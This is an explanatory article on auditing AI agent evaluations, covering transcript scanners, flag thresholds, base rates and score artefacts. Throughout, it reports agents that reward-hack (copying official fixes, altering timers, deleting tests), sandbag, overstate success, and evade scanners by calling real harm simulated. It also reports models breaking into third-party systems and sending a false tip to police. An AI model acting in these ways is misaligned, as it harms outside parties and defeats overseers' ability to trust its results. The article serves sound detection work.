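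The judges found nearly all of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. By Kirgis and colleagues' own verdicts, GPT-5 was right about 23 of the 35 tasks it flagged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 24 of 33. If the team had accepted all of GPT-5's flags, it would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. Human reviewers disagreed too. A separate manual review by Amazon AGI listed 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also judged faulty, and the two teams differed on nine of the 50 tasks overall.

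Average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after the team excluded half of the tasks as faulty, which implies that the excluded tasks averaged only about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have nearly doubled the average, whether or not the tasks were faulty, so the rise is no evidence that the exclusions were right. That evidence comes from the manual check, which is why the disagreement with Amazon's reviewers matters.

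### Keyword searches and scanners

Score patterns point to suspicious tasks, but a person or an automated tool still has to find out what happened in each run. The pipeline by Dubois and colleagues has seven steps: define the purpose, build a database of transcripts, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results.

An example using Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string, illustrates the steps. Scores were unexpectedly low. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, researchers saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway through. They then narrowed their question from "can we trust this evaluation?" to "did refusals cause these failures?"

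An initial search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many others, because models refuse in many different ways and a keyword search only catches wording that somebody anticipated. Keyword searches are also a poor way to compare models, since one model could seem more willing to comply than another just because it phrases its refusals differently.

The team then wrote a language model scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. An early version sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make the scanner's job clearer. They tested the scanner against 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. It scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

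F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test also turned up agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. The team added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner.

Several of the guide's recommendations deal with common scanner mistakes. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, so the guide advises asking for an explanation and a reference to the relevant lines. They handle long transcripts poorly, so splitting the transcripts often helps. A scanner for cheating may need the intended solution, because an illegitimate shortcut can look like ordinary work. Changing the underlying model means validating the whole scanner again. The guide also suggests running keyword searches and model scanners side by side and reading the cases where they disagree.

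Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so the score of 0.998 is probably close to the best case. Dubois and colleagues, citing METR's MALT dataset, note that scanners detect explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones.

### How well scanners find flawed tasks

In a July 2026 study, Mohl and colleagues built four scanners, each to detect a different flaw: an answer the agent could access, a broken tool, an unclear answer format, or an answer the agent could guess. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners on transcripts from held-out tasks. Human graders rated each possible flaw from 0 to 3, and those rated 2 or higher counted as real.

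| Flaw | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within reach | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Guessable answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Some flagged results had clear problems. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot. It skipped the scripts and read the labels in the plotting code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

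Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. The GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools kept flagging packages that CORE-Bench leaves out on purpose. In a customer service benchmark, GPT-5.4 flagged a customer's message about which order contained a tablet as a leaked answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified it as ordinary conversation. In scans for accessible answers, counting a flag from either model raised recall to 75% but lowered precision to 37%. A stricter rule based on the average of the two models' ratings gave 39% recall and 64% precision.

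The recall figures depend on how the team chose transcripts for human review. Flaws were rare, so a random sample would have contained very few. The team aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. If graders read 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts, each flaw they find counts as 20.

GPT-5.4 caught nine of the ten broken tools in the reviewed sample, a recall of 90%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 74%, because the one miss stood for several unread transcripts. With only ten real cases, this estimate is very rough, and its 95% interval ran from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' output on these transcripts, which may have biased their ratings towards the scanners' verdicts and made the scanners look better.

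Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts a team needs before it can rule out a common flaw. This is the calculation for rare acts from the previous section, with an allowance for flaws that the reviewer misses. If p is the true rate of the flaw and r is the reviewer's recall, then:

(1 − p × r)^n = 0.05

Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 75 clean transcripts for a human with 80% recall and about 120 for a scanner with 50% recall. Both figures assume that people check every flag, so no false alarms remain.

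### Three ways to catch reward hacking

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared language model judges with simpler mechanical checks for reward hacking. The team gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. To detect this, the team held back up to 30% of the test cases for each problem and checked whether the agent's program failed them. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language model judges assess the solutions. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

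The hidden tests were an imperfect screen. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that gave up on a general solution, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. In three other runs, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that also passed the hidden tests.

The check for edits mostly found deleted test files. Gemini CLI deleted test files five times, each time after its program had already passed. Gabor and colleagues counted this as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, because the deletions didn't improve the score.

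The model judges did best. Across 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were true cases of reward hacking, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised three false alarms. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed six. All but one of GPT-5's errors came on a few ambiguous problems where the tests rejected valid answers or were wrong. On one of these problems, many pairs of numbers were correct for the first sample input, but the grader accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent could hardly pass without copying the expected answer, so a flag there is as much evidence about the task as about the agent. The judges hadn't seen the test cases, and GPT-5 judged two programs that matched wrong tests to be honest mistakes.

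These results are probably too favourable to the judges. Gabor and colleagues reviewed every case that any method flagged but only spot-checked the rest, and they counted unflagged runs as honest, so a case that every method missed would not appear among the 12. Mohl and colleagues found fewer flaws per flag on more complicated tasks, and Gabor and colleagues expect contest programming to be easier for judges than large codebases.

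### Why reviewers need both passes and failures

Many screens flag only passes or only failures, which biases the score even if reviewers judge every flagged result correctly. For example, checking suspiciously short passes can only remove successes, while checking failed runs for infrastructure errors can only add them.

Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs. The grader wrongly fails five of those runs and wrongly passes five of the other 50, so the recorded score is still 50%. A team that reviews only the failures will restore five successes and report 55%. A team that reviews only the passes will remove five and report 45%. Both scores are less accurate than the original, even though every verdict the teams reached was correct.

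Teams are more likely to investigate results that surprise them, such as failures by a model they expected to be strong or successes by one they expected to be weak.

The rubric in the τ-Bench Airline study has this problem, because step 1 lets the judges skip any run that passed. That made sense for Kirgis and colleagues, who were investigating whether the benchmark understated what agents can do. But the judges would not have reported any tasks that agents passed when they should have failed, so the corrected average of 40.0% may be somewhat too high.

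In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor and colleagues warn that studies that look only at fully passing runs may miss cases of cheating. Claude Code sometimes wrote a few expected answers into its program and still failed the visible tests. Such runs don't inflate the score, so a team measuring capability can ignore them, but a team measuring how often the agent cheats needs to count them.

The remedy is to add a random sample of ordinary passes and failures to the flagged runs, judge them all by the same rubric, and weight the results as Mohl and colleagues did. How much of this a team needs depends on its question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a search for rare, harmful acts, such as an agent deleting a database, may need only a few confirmed incidents. The main danger in such a search is missing an incident, since people can easily check the few runs it flags. Correcting a score is more demanding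 because wrongly excused failures and undetected false passes both distort it.

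## Where to set the threshold for a flag

Many scanners give each run a score, such as 0 to 10 for how strongly the transcript suggests cheating. Lowering the flag threshold raises recall, meaning the scanner catches more of the true cases, but it also sends more runs with no cheating to review. To miss fewer cases without adding false alarms, the team has to improve the scanner itself.

### Precision depends on the base rate

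Before choosing a threshold, a team should estimate what share of the flagged runs will turn out to be true cases. This share, the precision, depends on the scanner's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are true cases. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Among N runs there are bN true cases, and the scanner flags rbN of them. There are also (1 − b)N innocent runs, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Therefore:

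precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 400 runs (4%), and the scanner has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The scanner flags about 14 of the 16 cheating runs and about 19 of the 384 other runs. Only 41% of the flags are correct, because runs without cheating outnumber cheating runs by 24 to 1. The table shows results for the same scanner at other base rates.

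| Base rate | True cases in 400 runs | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 272 | 4 | 99% |
| 4% | 16 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 41% |
| 2% | 8 | 6.8 | 19.6 | 26% |
| 1% | 4 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 2% |

Below 4%, the number of false flags hardly changes while the true flags dwindle.

Reported base rates of misconduct vary widely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites one set of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, and a study that found severe misconduct, such as flagrantly overstating success, in nearly 2% of real coding sessions. With the same error rates, a scanner whose flags are almost always right on the first set of tasks could be wrong about most of its flags in the coding sessions.

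For the same reason, precision measured on a test set may not apply to real runs. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to check a scanner's labels against human judgement on a balanced sample, preferably one they did not use to write the rubric. If half the sample are true cases, the scanner above has 94% precision. Its recall and false-positive rate change less between the test set and real runs, so a team should take those two figures from the test set and recalculate precision for the base rate it expects.

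Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If a higher threshold cut recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%, reviewers of the 400 runs would read about 13 transcripts instead of 33, and 71% of the flags would be true. However, they would miss about six cheating runs instead of two.

### What scanners achieved on METR's labelled transcripts

METR had been using language models to scan its evaluations for cheating and sandbagging, but it had no labelled transcripts to test them on. It therefore built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

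| Kind of run | Number | Reviewed by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples of suspect behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Examples that researchers prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No |

The natural examples include 103 cases of reward hacking. Staff found these by looking into anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using models to classify transcripts. They then reviewed each case by hand. They also looked for natural sandbagging and found only weaker signs, such as models that gave up with plenty of resources left.

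The researchers had to produce the clearer examples of sandbagging themselves, by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model's reasoning often included references to these instructions, which would have made detection too easy, so the researchers used another model to remove the references.

The scanners read each transcript in pieces and gave it a score from 0 to 10. To compare them without picking a threshold, METR used a measure called AUROC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It also equals the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random benign run, with ties counting as half:

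AUROC = P(S_true > S_benign) + ½ P(S_true = S_benign)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scanner gives 1. The best scanners reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would produce more flags than reviewers could handle. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, METR reports recall of 80% to 90% for the best scanners in its summary, but 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging in its more detailed results. With a 4% base rate, precision would be about 42% for reward hacking and 39% for sandbagging.

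The estimates for reward hacking are imprecise because there were only 103 true cases. A recall of 87% has a 95% interval from roughly 79% to 92%, even if the cases are independent. The main test also compared true cases only with entirely benign runs. Real evaluations contain other odd behaviour, such as brute-forcing an answer, which could raise the number of false alarms.

The sandbagging result is harder to generalise. A model that sandbags on its own initiative might imitate a weaker model and leave no sign of this in its transcript. Hiding the model's reasoning from the scanner made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking, but made it clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. METR says that evaluators should probably not rely on this kind of scan to catch sandbagging, and regards a good result on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

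Adjusting the threshold also does not help with some missed cases. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The agent described this in a code comment as a "performance trick", yet the scanner, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0. A threshold low enough to catch this run would have flagged every run. The scanners also rarely used scores between the extremes, so moving a threshold from 3 to 7 might barely change which runs they flag.

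### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the goal of an analysis sets its burden of proof, which is why missed cases matter most in a search for rare, dangerous acts. A simple cost comparison leads to the same conclusion. If p is the chance that a run is a true case, it is worth reviewing when:

p × (cost of missing a true case) > cost of a review

If a review takes one hour and the team would spend 1,000 hours to avoid missing a true case, it should review any run with more than a 0.1% chance of being a true case. The team should set the threshold using the chance for runs just above it, because even if 41% of all flagged runs are true cases, many of the low-scoring ones may be hardly worth reading.

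A team that wants to estimate how often a model cheats needs to know both error rates. If q is the share of runs that the scanner flags, then q = rb + f(1 − b), and solving for the base rate gives:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example of 400 runs, the scanner flags 8.2% of them, and the formula correctly returns a base rate of 4% if the team uses the true false-positive rate, f, of 5%. If the team believes f is 4%, it will estimate a base rate of 5.2%, and if it believes f is 7%, it will estimate 1.5%. Small mistakes about f change the estimate this much because most of the flags are false.

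Reviewing every flag removes this problem if the reviewers judge correctly. The team can then estimate the total number of cases by dividing the number of confirmed cases by recall, so 14 confirmed cases at 85% recall give an estimate of about 16. The team still needs a good estimate of recall.

### Anthropic's search of its past evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each incident, the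 prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is a base rate of about 1 in 23,500. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a scanner would have raised about 7,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would have been correct. Searches on this scale need a much lower false-positive rate or several stages of screening.

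The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The review covered only cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed the model might have had internet access, although Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes it as "company-wide". To save time, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR. A lower flag threshold would not have helped, because the search did not cover those transcripts.

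Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. A first stage that takes little compute makes a search of this size practical, but Claude never reviews the true cases it misses. If each stage catches 90% of the true cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

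The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A method with a recall of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time. The company also already knew about these incidents when it designed the search.

The result also depends on how serious an act must be to count. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes further cases from the company's transcript reviews. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police through a form on their website. In another, Claude Mythos 5 requested an access token from a state agency's website to avoid paying a fee for data. Both seem milder than breaking into a company's database, but a team counting every unauthorised act on a live website would include them.

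Human reviewers can miss cases too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Low precision may encourage this mistake, since reviewers who reject many flags in a row can come to expect the next one to be false.

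The overall share of true cases that a search confirms is therefore a product:

share confirmed = coverage × recall × share of true flags that reviewers uphold

With 90% coverage, 85% recall and reviewers who uphold 90% of true flags, a team confirms 69% of the true cases. These factors also determine how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. How reassuring this is depends on which transcripts the scan covered and how many known cases it could detect.

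### When a team runs many tests

Teams also flag tasks by statistical test, for example when a new model's pass rate differs from the expected rate with a p-value below 0.05. If a team tests 200 tasks this way, the test will flag about 10 by chance even if nothing unusual has happened on any of them (the multiple comparisons problem). A flag on a task that the team had singled out beforehand would still be some evidence of a real difference.

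The number of comparisons is often larger than it looks. A team that checks pass rates, run lengths and error counts on 200 tasks is making 600 comparisons, even if it reports only the few that stood out.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tests, it lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. But it can make real differences impossible to detect. If the expected pass rate is 50% and the model passes ten runs out of ten, the one-sided p-value is about 0.001, so even a perfect score would not produce a flag.

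False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags, and so sets a target for precision. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team orders its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit:

limit = kq / m

Here q is the share of false flags that the team will tolerate. It finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then flags that task and every task ranked above it. Suppose 16 of the 200 tasks have p-values below 0.05 and the team sets q at 10%. The six smallest p-values might look like this:

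| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0110 | 0.0030 |

If no later task is within its limit, the team flags five tasks. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first, and the uncorrected rule would flag all 16. The guarantee holds on average over many uses. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

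Whether to correct the threshold for multiple comparisons depends on how the team will use the flags. If a flag only sends a task to a reviewer, ten false flags lead to ten unnecessary reviews, while a strict correction could save that day's work but hide a dangerous capability. If the team plans to report the flagged tasks as places where the model is unusually strong, it needs either the correction or fresh evidence from rerunning the tasks. A task that crossed the 5% threshold by chance has only a 5% chance of doing so again, provided that the team analyses the new runs separately.

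### Why to fix the threshold before seeing the results

These calculations assume that the team chose its rule before it saw the results. In the invented case from the first section, earlier models spent forty minutes on the task, so a rule that flags any pass in under a tenth of the usual time would flag anything under four minutes, including the three-minute pass. A team that saw the pass first could have set the cut-off at four minutes to flag it or at two minutes to leave it alone, and either number would look reasonable in a report.

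Choosing the threshold afterwards also makes comparisons between models unfair. If a team suspects one model of cheating and lowers the threshold for that model's runs, it will probably find more cheating in them, even if all the models cheat equally often. The threshold, the scanner and its prompt should therefore be the same for every model in the comparison.

A team can set the threshold in advance using labelled transcripts from earlier models. It decides how many false alarms its reviewers can handle, as METR did, and finds the score that keeps the scanner within that limit. It should also write down the grounds for dismissing a flag, because otherwise reviewers can loosen the rule later without changing the threshold.

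A preset threshold shouldn't stop anyone from investigating something alarming. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR found a few obvious reward hacks that its scanners had missed, and it would have made no sense to ignore them. But an evaluation team should record how it found each case. Cases from outside the preset search are evidence that the behaviour occurs, but adding them to one model's count and not to another's would distort the comparison.

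### Checking the runs that nobody flagged

A team that reviews only flagged runs can estimate the scanner's precision but learns almost nothing about its recall. To find what the scanner missed, someone has to read unflagged runs. In the example of 400 runs, the scanner leaves about 367 unflagged, and about two of those are cheating runs.

A small random check of the unflagged runs can easily miss cheating. If reviewers read 60 of the 367 and find none, the other 307 could still contain as many as 16 cheating runs, at 95% confidence. With 14 confirmed cases among the flags, recall could then be as low as 47%. A clean sample of 60 rules out a very poor scanner but can't establish that recall is 85%.

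Searches can miss many runs with suspect behaviour, as the presumed benign runs in MALT show. Based on the runs its reviewers had checked, METR estimated that 6% of the labels in the unreviewed part are wrong. That would be about 490 runs with some suspect behaviour, almost three times the 171 natural examples that the searches had found, though some may be minor or ambiguous. The reported scanner results use only the reviewed runs, so the error doesn't affect them directly, but anyone who treats all 8,229 presumed benign runs as clean will count some correct flags as false alarms.

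Teams can get more from the same number of reviews by reading a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as Mohl and colleagues did. They should still read some of the lowest-scoring runs, since the run with the altered clock in MALT scored 0. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs and hiding the scanner's verdict also helps reviewers read both with equal care.

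Random checks are impractical for very rare behaviour. Anthropic says that before July it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 5% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six incident runs. Teams can instead estimate recall by inserting known examples among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the scanner finds.

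The known examples need to resemble the cases that a scanner might miss. When Anthropic tested new scanners on its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning caught all but the Claude Mythos 5 incident. In that case, the model had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while asserting in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which led the scanners to judge that no real harm was occurring. A test using only examples in which the model openly describes its misconduct would have overestimated the scanners' recall.

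## Telling a measurement artefact from genuine behaviour

Once reviewers confirm that something odd happened in a run, they still have to find the cause. In the hypothetical debugging case, removing the repaired program and rerunning the task was enough, because there was one obvious possible cause. Often there are several, and some faults lower a score instead of raising it.

### Artefacts that raise a score

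Most artefacts that raise a score come from leaked answers or gaps in the grading, and CAISI found both in its old transcripts. On the Cybench security puzzles, some agents with internet access looked up published solutions, and CAISI confirmed three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3. In another case, agents could find the solution without the internet because a Cybench configuration file they could open happened to contain it.

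The scaffold can leak answers too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, then used language models to search some of the transcripts. One scaffold for τ-Bench Airline gave the agent worked examples, some of which were actual benchmark tasks. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official code. The team noticed the leak only after finishing the runs, and excluded the scaffold from its analysis. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the answer key online eight times.

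Sorting the cases by task and by model helps to distinguish faulty tasks from problems with a model's behaviour. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models from two developers caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability, and did so on the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks and found five passes in which the code satisfied the tests without fixing the problem, all from o4-mini. If every model had been equally likely to produce each case, all five would have come from a single model only about once in 600 times, so o4-mini was probably more prone to this than the others. Both passes that relied on a newer version of the code came from o3, but two cases would come from the same model by chance one time in five.

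NIST presents these rates as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a solution from the puzzle's wording, and none guessed correctly.

### Artefacts that lower a score

The UK AI Security Institute found a serious fault of the opposite kind when it examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. The transcripts came from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, anonymised as B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate did not distinguish these runs from other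 failures.

Correcting a score for refusals afterwards is hard. If a model refuses 30% of its runs and passes half of the rest, its recorded pass rate is 35%, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 50%. But this correction works only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used its main tools on seven, so it seems to have refused hard tasks more often. The institute concluded that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but the transcripts can't show how much higher.

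Other models gave up more gradually. Three of them called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in nearly every one, and some wrote long messages of resignation. Different prompts might have kept them working. If so, the failures came partly from the set-up, but the institute had not tested this.

If the institute had been testing how the released product responds to dangerous requests, B4's refusals would have been genuine behaviour and not an artefact.

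Missing resources and confusing instructions also lower scores. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. These barriers didn't necessarily cause the failures, since almost every run on two of the benchmarks had at least one failed tool call, including the successful runs. The evidence about instructions is more direct. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold told them to give an answer and mark it as false. Some models then returned an explanation for abstaining, which the grader marked as a wrong answer.

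Graders can also be too strict. The creators of CORE-Bench, the paper-reproduction benchmark, ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. The standard formula for such an interval is:

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/3)

Here x̄ is the mean of the three results, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant (about 4.3 for three results). If the paper's code gives exactly the same number every time, s is zero and the interval has no width. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only by a rounding error.

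*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains why nobody had noticed the grading errors. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, so most failures were real. Later agents solved more tasks, sometimes by correct methods the creators hadn't foreseen, until grading errors made up most of the remaining failures. An unchanged benchmark can therefore become less accurate as models improve.

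### What each test can exclude

Reviewers have several tests for separating these explanations, and each excludes something different.

| Test | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | That the model solved the task as intended, or that it tried at all | Why the model acted as it did |
| Repair the suspected fault and rerun | That the result depended on the fault | Whether the repair also removed something legitimate |
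| Change one feature of the prompt | That the behaviour occurs regardless of that feature | Whether the feature will be present in deployment |
| Swap the scaffold | That a low score is the model's limit | Which scaffold best represents real use |
| Swap the grader | That the score depends on one grader's errors | Errors that both graders make |
| Resample from a chosen step | That the step had no effect on the outcome | What motivated the step |
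| Compare with an independent measure | That the result is peculiar to one test | Faults that both measures share |

A result that passes one test can still fail another. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an investigation of misbehaving models, recommends combining several methods because investigators rarely have a known right answer to check their conclusions against.

### Repairing the fault and rerunning

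If a model passes a question by using a leaked answer, the team can mark the response as wrong or rerun the question without the leak. Anthropic did both on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved detection pipeline flagged more unintended solutions.

In the multi-agent configuration, the pipeline flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent configuration, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as incorrect without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

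Each score fell by the equivalent of three questions. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 multi-agent solutions as incorrect, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Marking a tainted pass as wrong assumes that the model couldn't have found the answer legitimately, and for most of these questions that assumption was false.

The reruns don't show that the other three passes depended on the leaks either. A model that answers 87% of questions correctly will, on average, fail one or two out of eleven typical questions on a second attempt, and these questions may have been harder than usual. Anthropic would have had to rerun each question several times to tell whether the failures came from removing the leak or from chance.

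Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records similar corrections. The single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after Anthropic marked nine solutions incorrect. The multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07% after the pipeline flagged 11. The second drop equals about seven questions, which suggests that about four of the 11 were still counted as correct.

Fixing a fault in an evaluation can also remove legitimate resources. According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks and their answers. But Hugging Face also hosts documentation and data that an agent might use legitimately, so copied answers may not explain the whole drop.

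CAISI had to make the same trade-off, since cutting off all internet access would have prevented the cheating but created a new artefact that lowers scores. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and that in cyber tasks they also consulted manuals and a database of factorised numbers. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline but lets agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved sites.

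*CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after two major fixes to close loopholes in the benchmark. Success rates should fall if some earlier passes relied on the loopholes, but they would also fall if a fix had made a fair task harder, so someone still has to check that the intended solution works.

### Swapping the scaffold and the grader

CORE-Bench is an unusually clear example because its team changed the scaffold first and the grading afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. The table compares four models under the original grading. The Claude Code score for Opus 4.1 comes from the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*.

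| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The swap shows that 42% was far below what Opus 4.5 could do. It doesn't show that Claude Code measures every model better, because Opus 4.1 scored lower in it. The percentages correspond to 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1 lost only four, which could be chance, while Opus 4.5 gained sixteen.

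In the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 had looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. Using the same scaffold for every model can favour the models that suit it. The CORE-Bench team doesn't know what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

The team then checked the grading by hand. It accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks affected by grading errors, and removed a ninth task because the data it needed had disappeared from the web. The score rose from 78% to 95%, with Opus 4.5 still failing two tasks. The team mostly looked for wrongly rejected answers, so it would have missed any that the grader wrongly accepted. The 95% also can't be compared with other agents' scores until their answers are regraded the same way.

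A second, independent set of papers can test the result further. The team had held this set back until an agent passed 80%, and it announced that it would now open the set for evaluation. If an agent scores similarly on it, quirks of the first set are unlikely to explain the 95%. However, both sets require agents to reproduce only selected results from each paper, so neither tests whether an agent can reproduce an entire study.

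### Resampling from a chosen step

A transcript may contain a step that looks like the cause of what followed. To test this, evaluators can restart the run many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If A_i is the step, x the prompt and m the outcome of interest, the effect of the step is:

E[m | x, A_0, …, A_i] − E[m | x, A_0, …, A_(i−1)]

The first term is the average outcome when the step stays in the transcript, and the second is the average when the model chooses that step again.

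Gerson and Aditya used this method on models playing a board game against an opponent they could not beat fairly. A model could cheat, or it could give up points for a hint. When o3 tried early on to inspect the opponent's code, it was more likely to cheat later. The attempt always failed, so the later cheating can't have resulted from anything o3 learned from the code.

The researchers resampled four runs, with 20 samples at each point. In one run that ended with a hint, the share of samples in which o3 chose the hint over cheating rose from about 50% to 80% over a few steps. They call this moderate evidence, which seems right, since the rise is about two standard errors at that sample size and they singled out these steps because the changes there were the largest.

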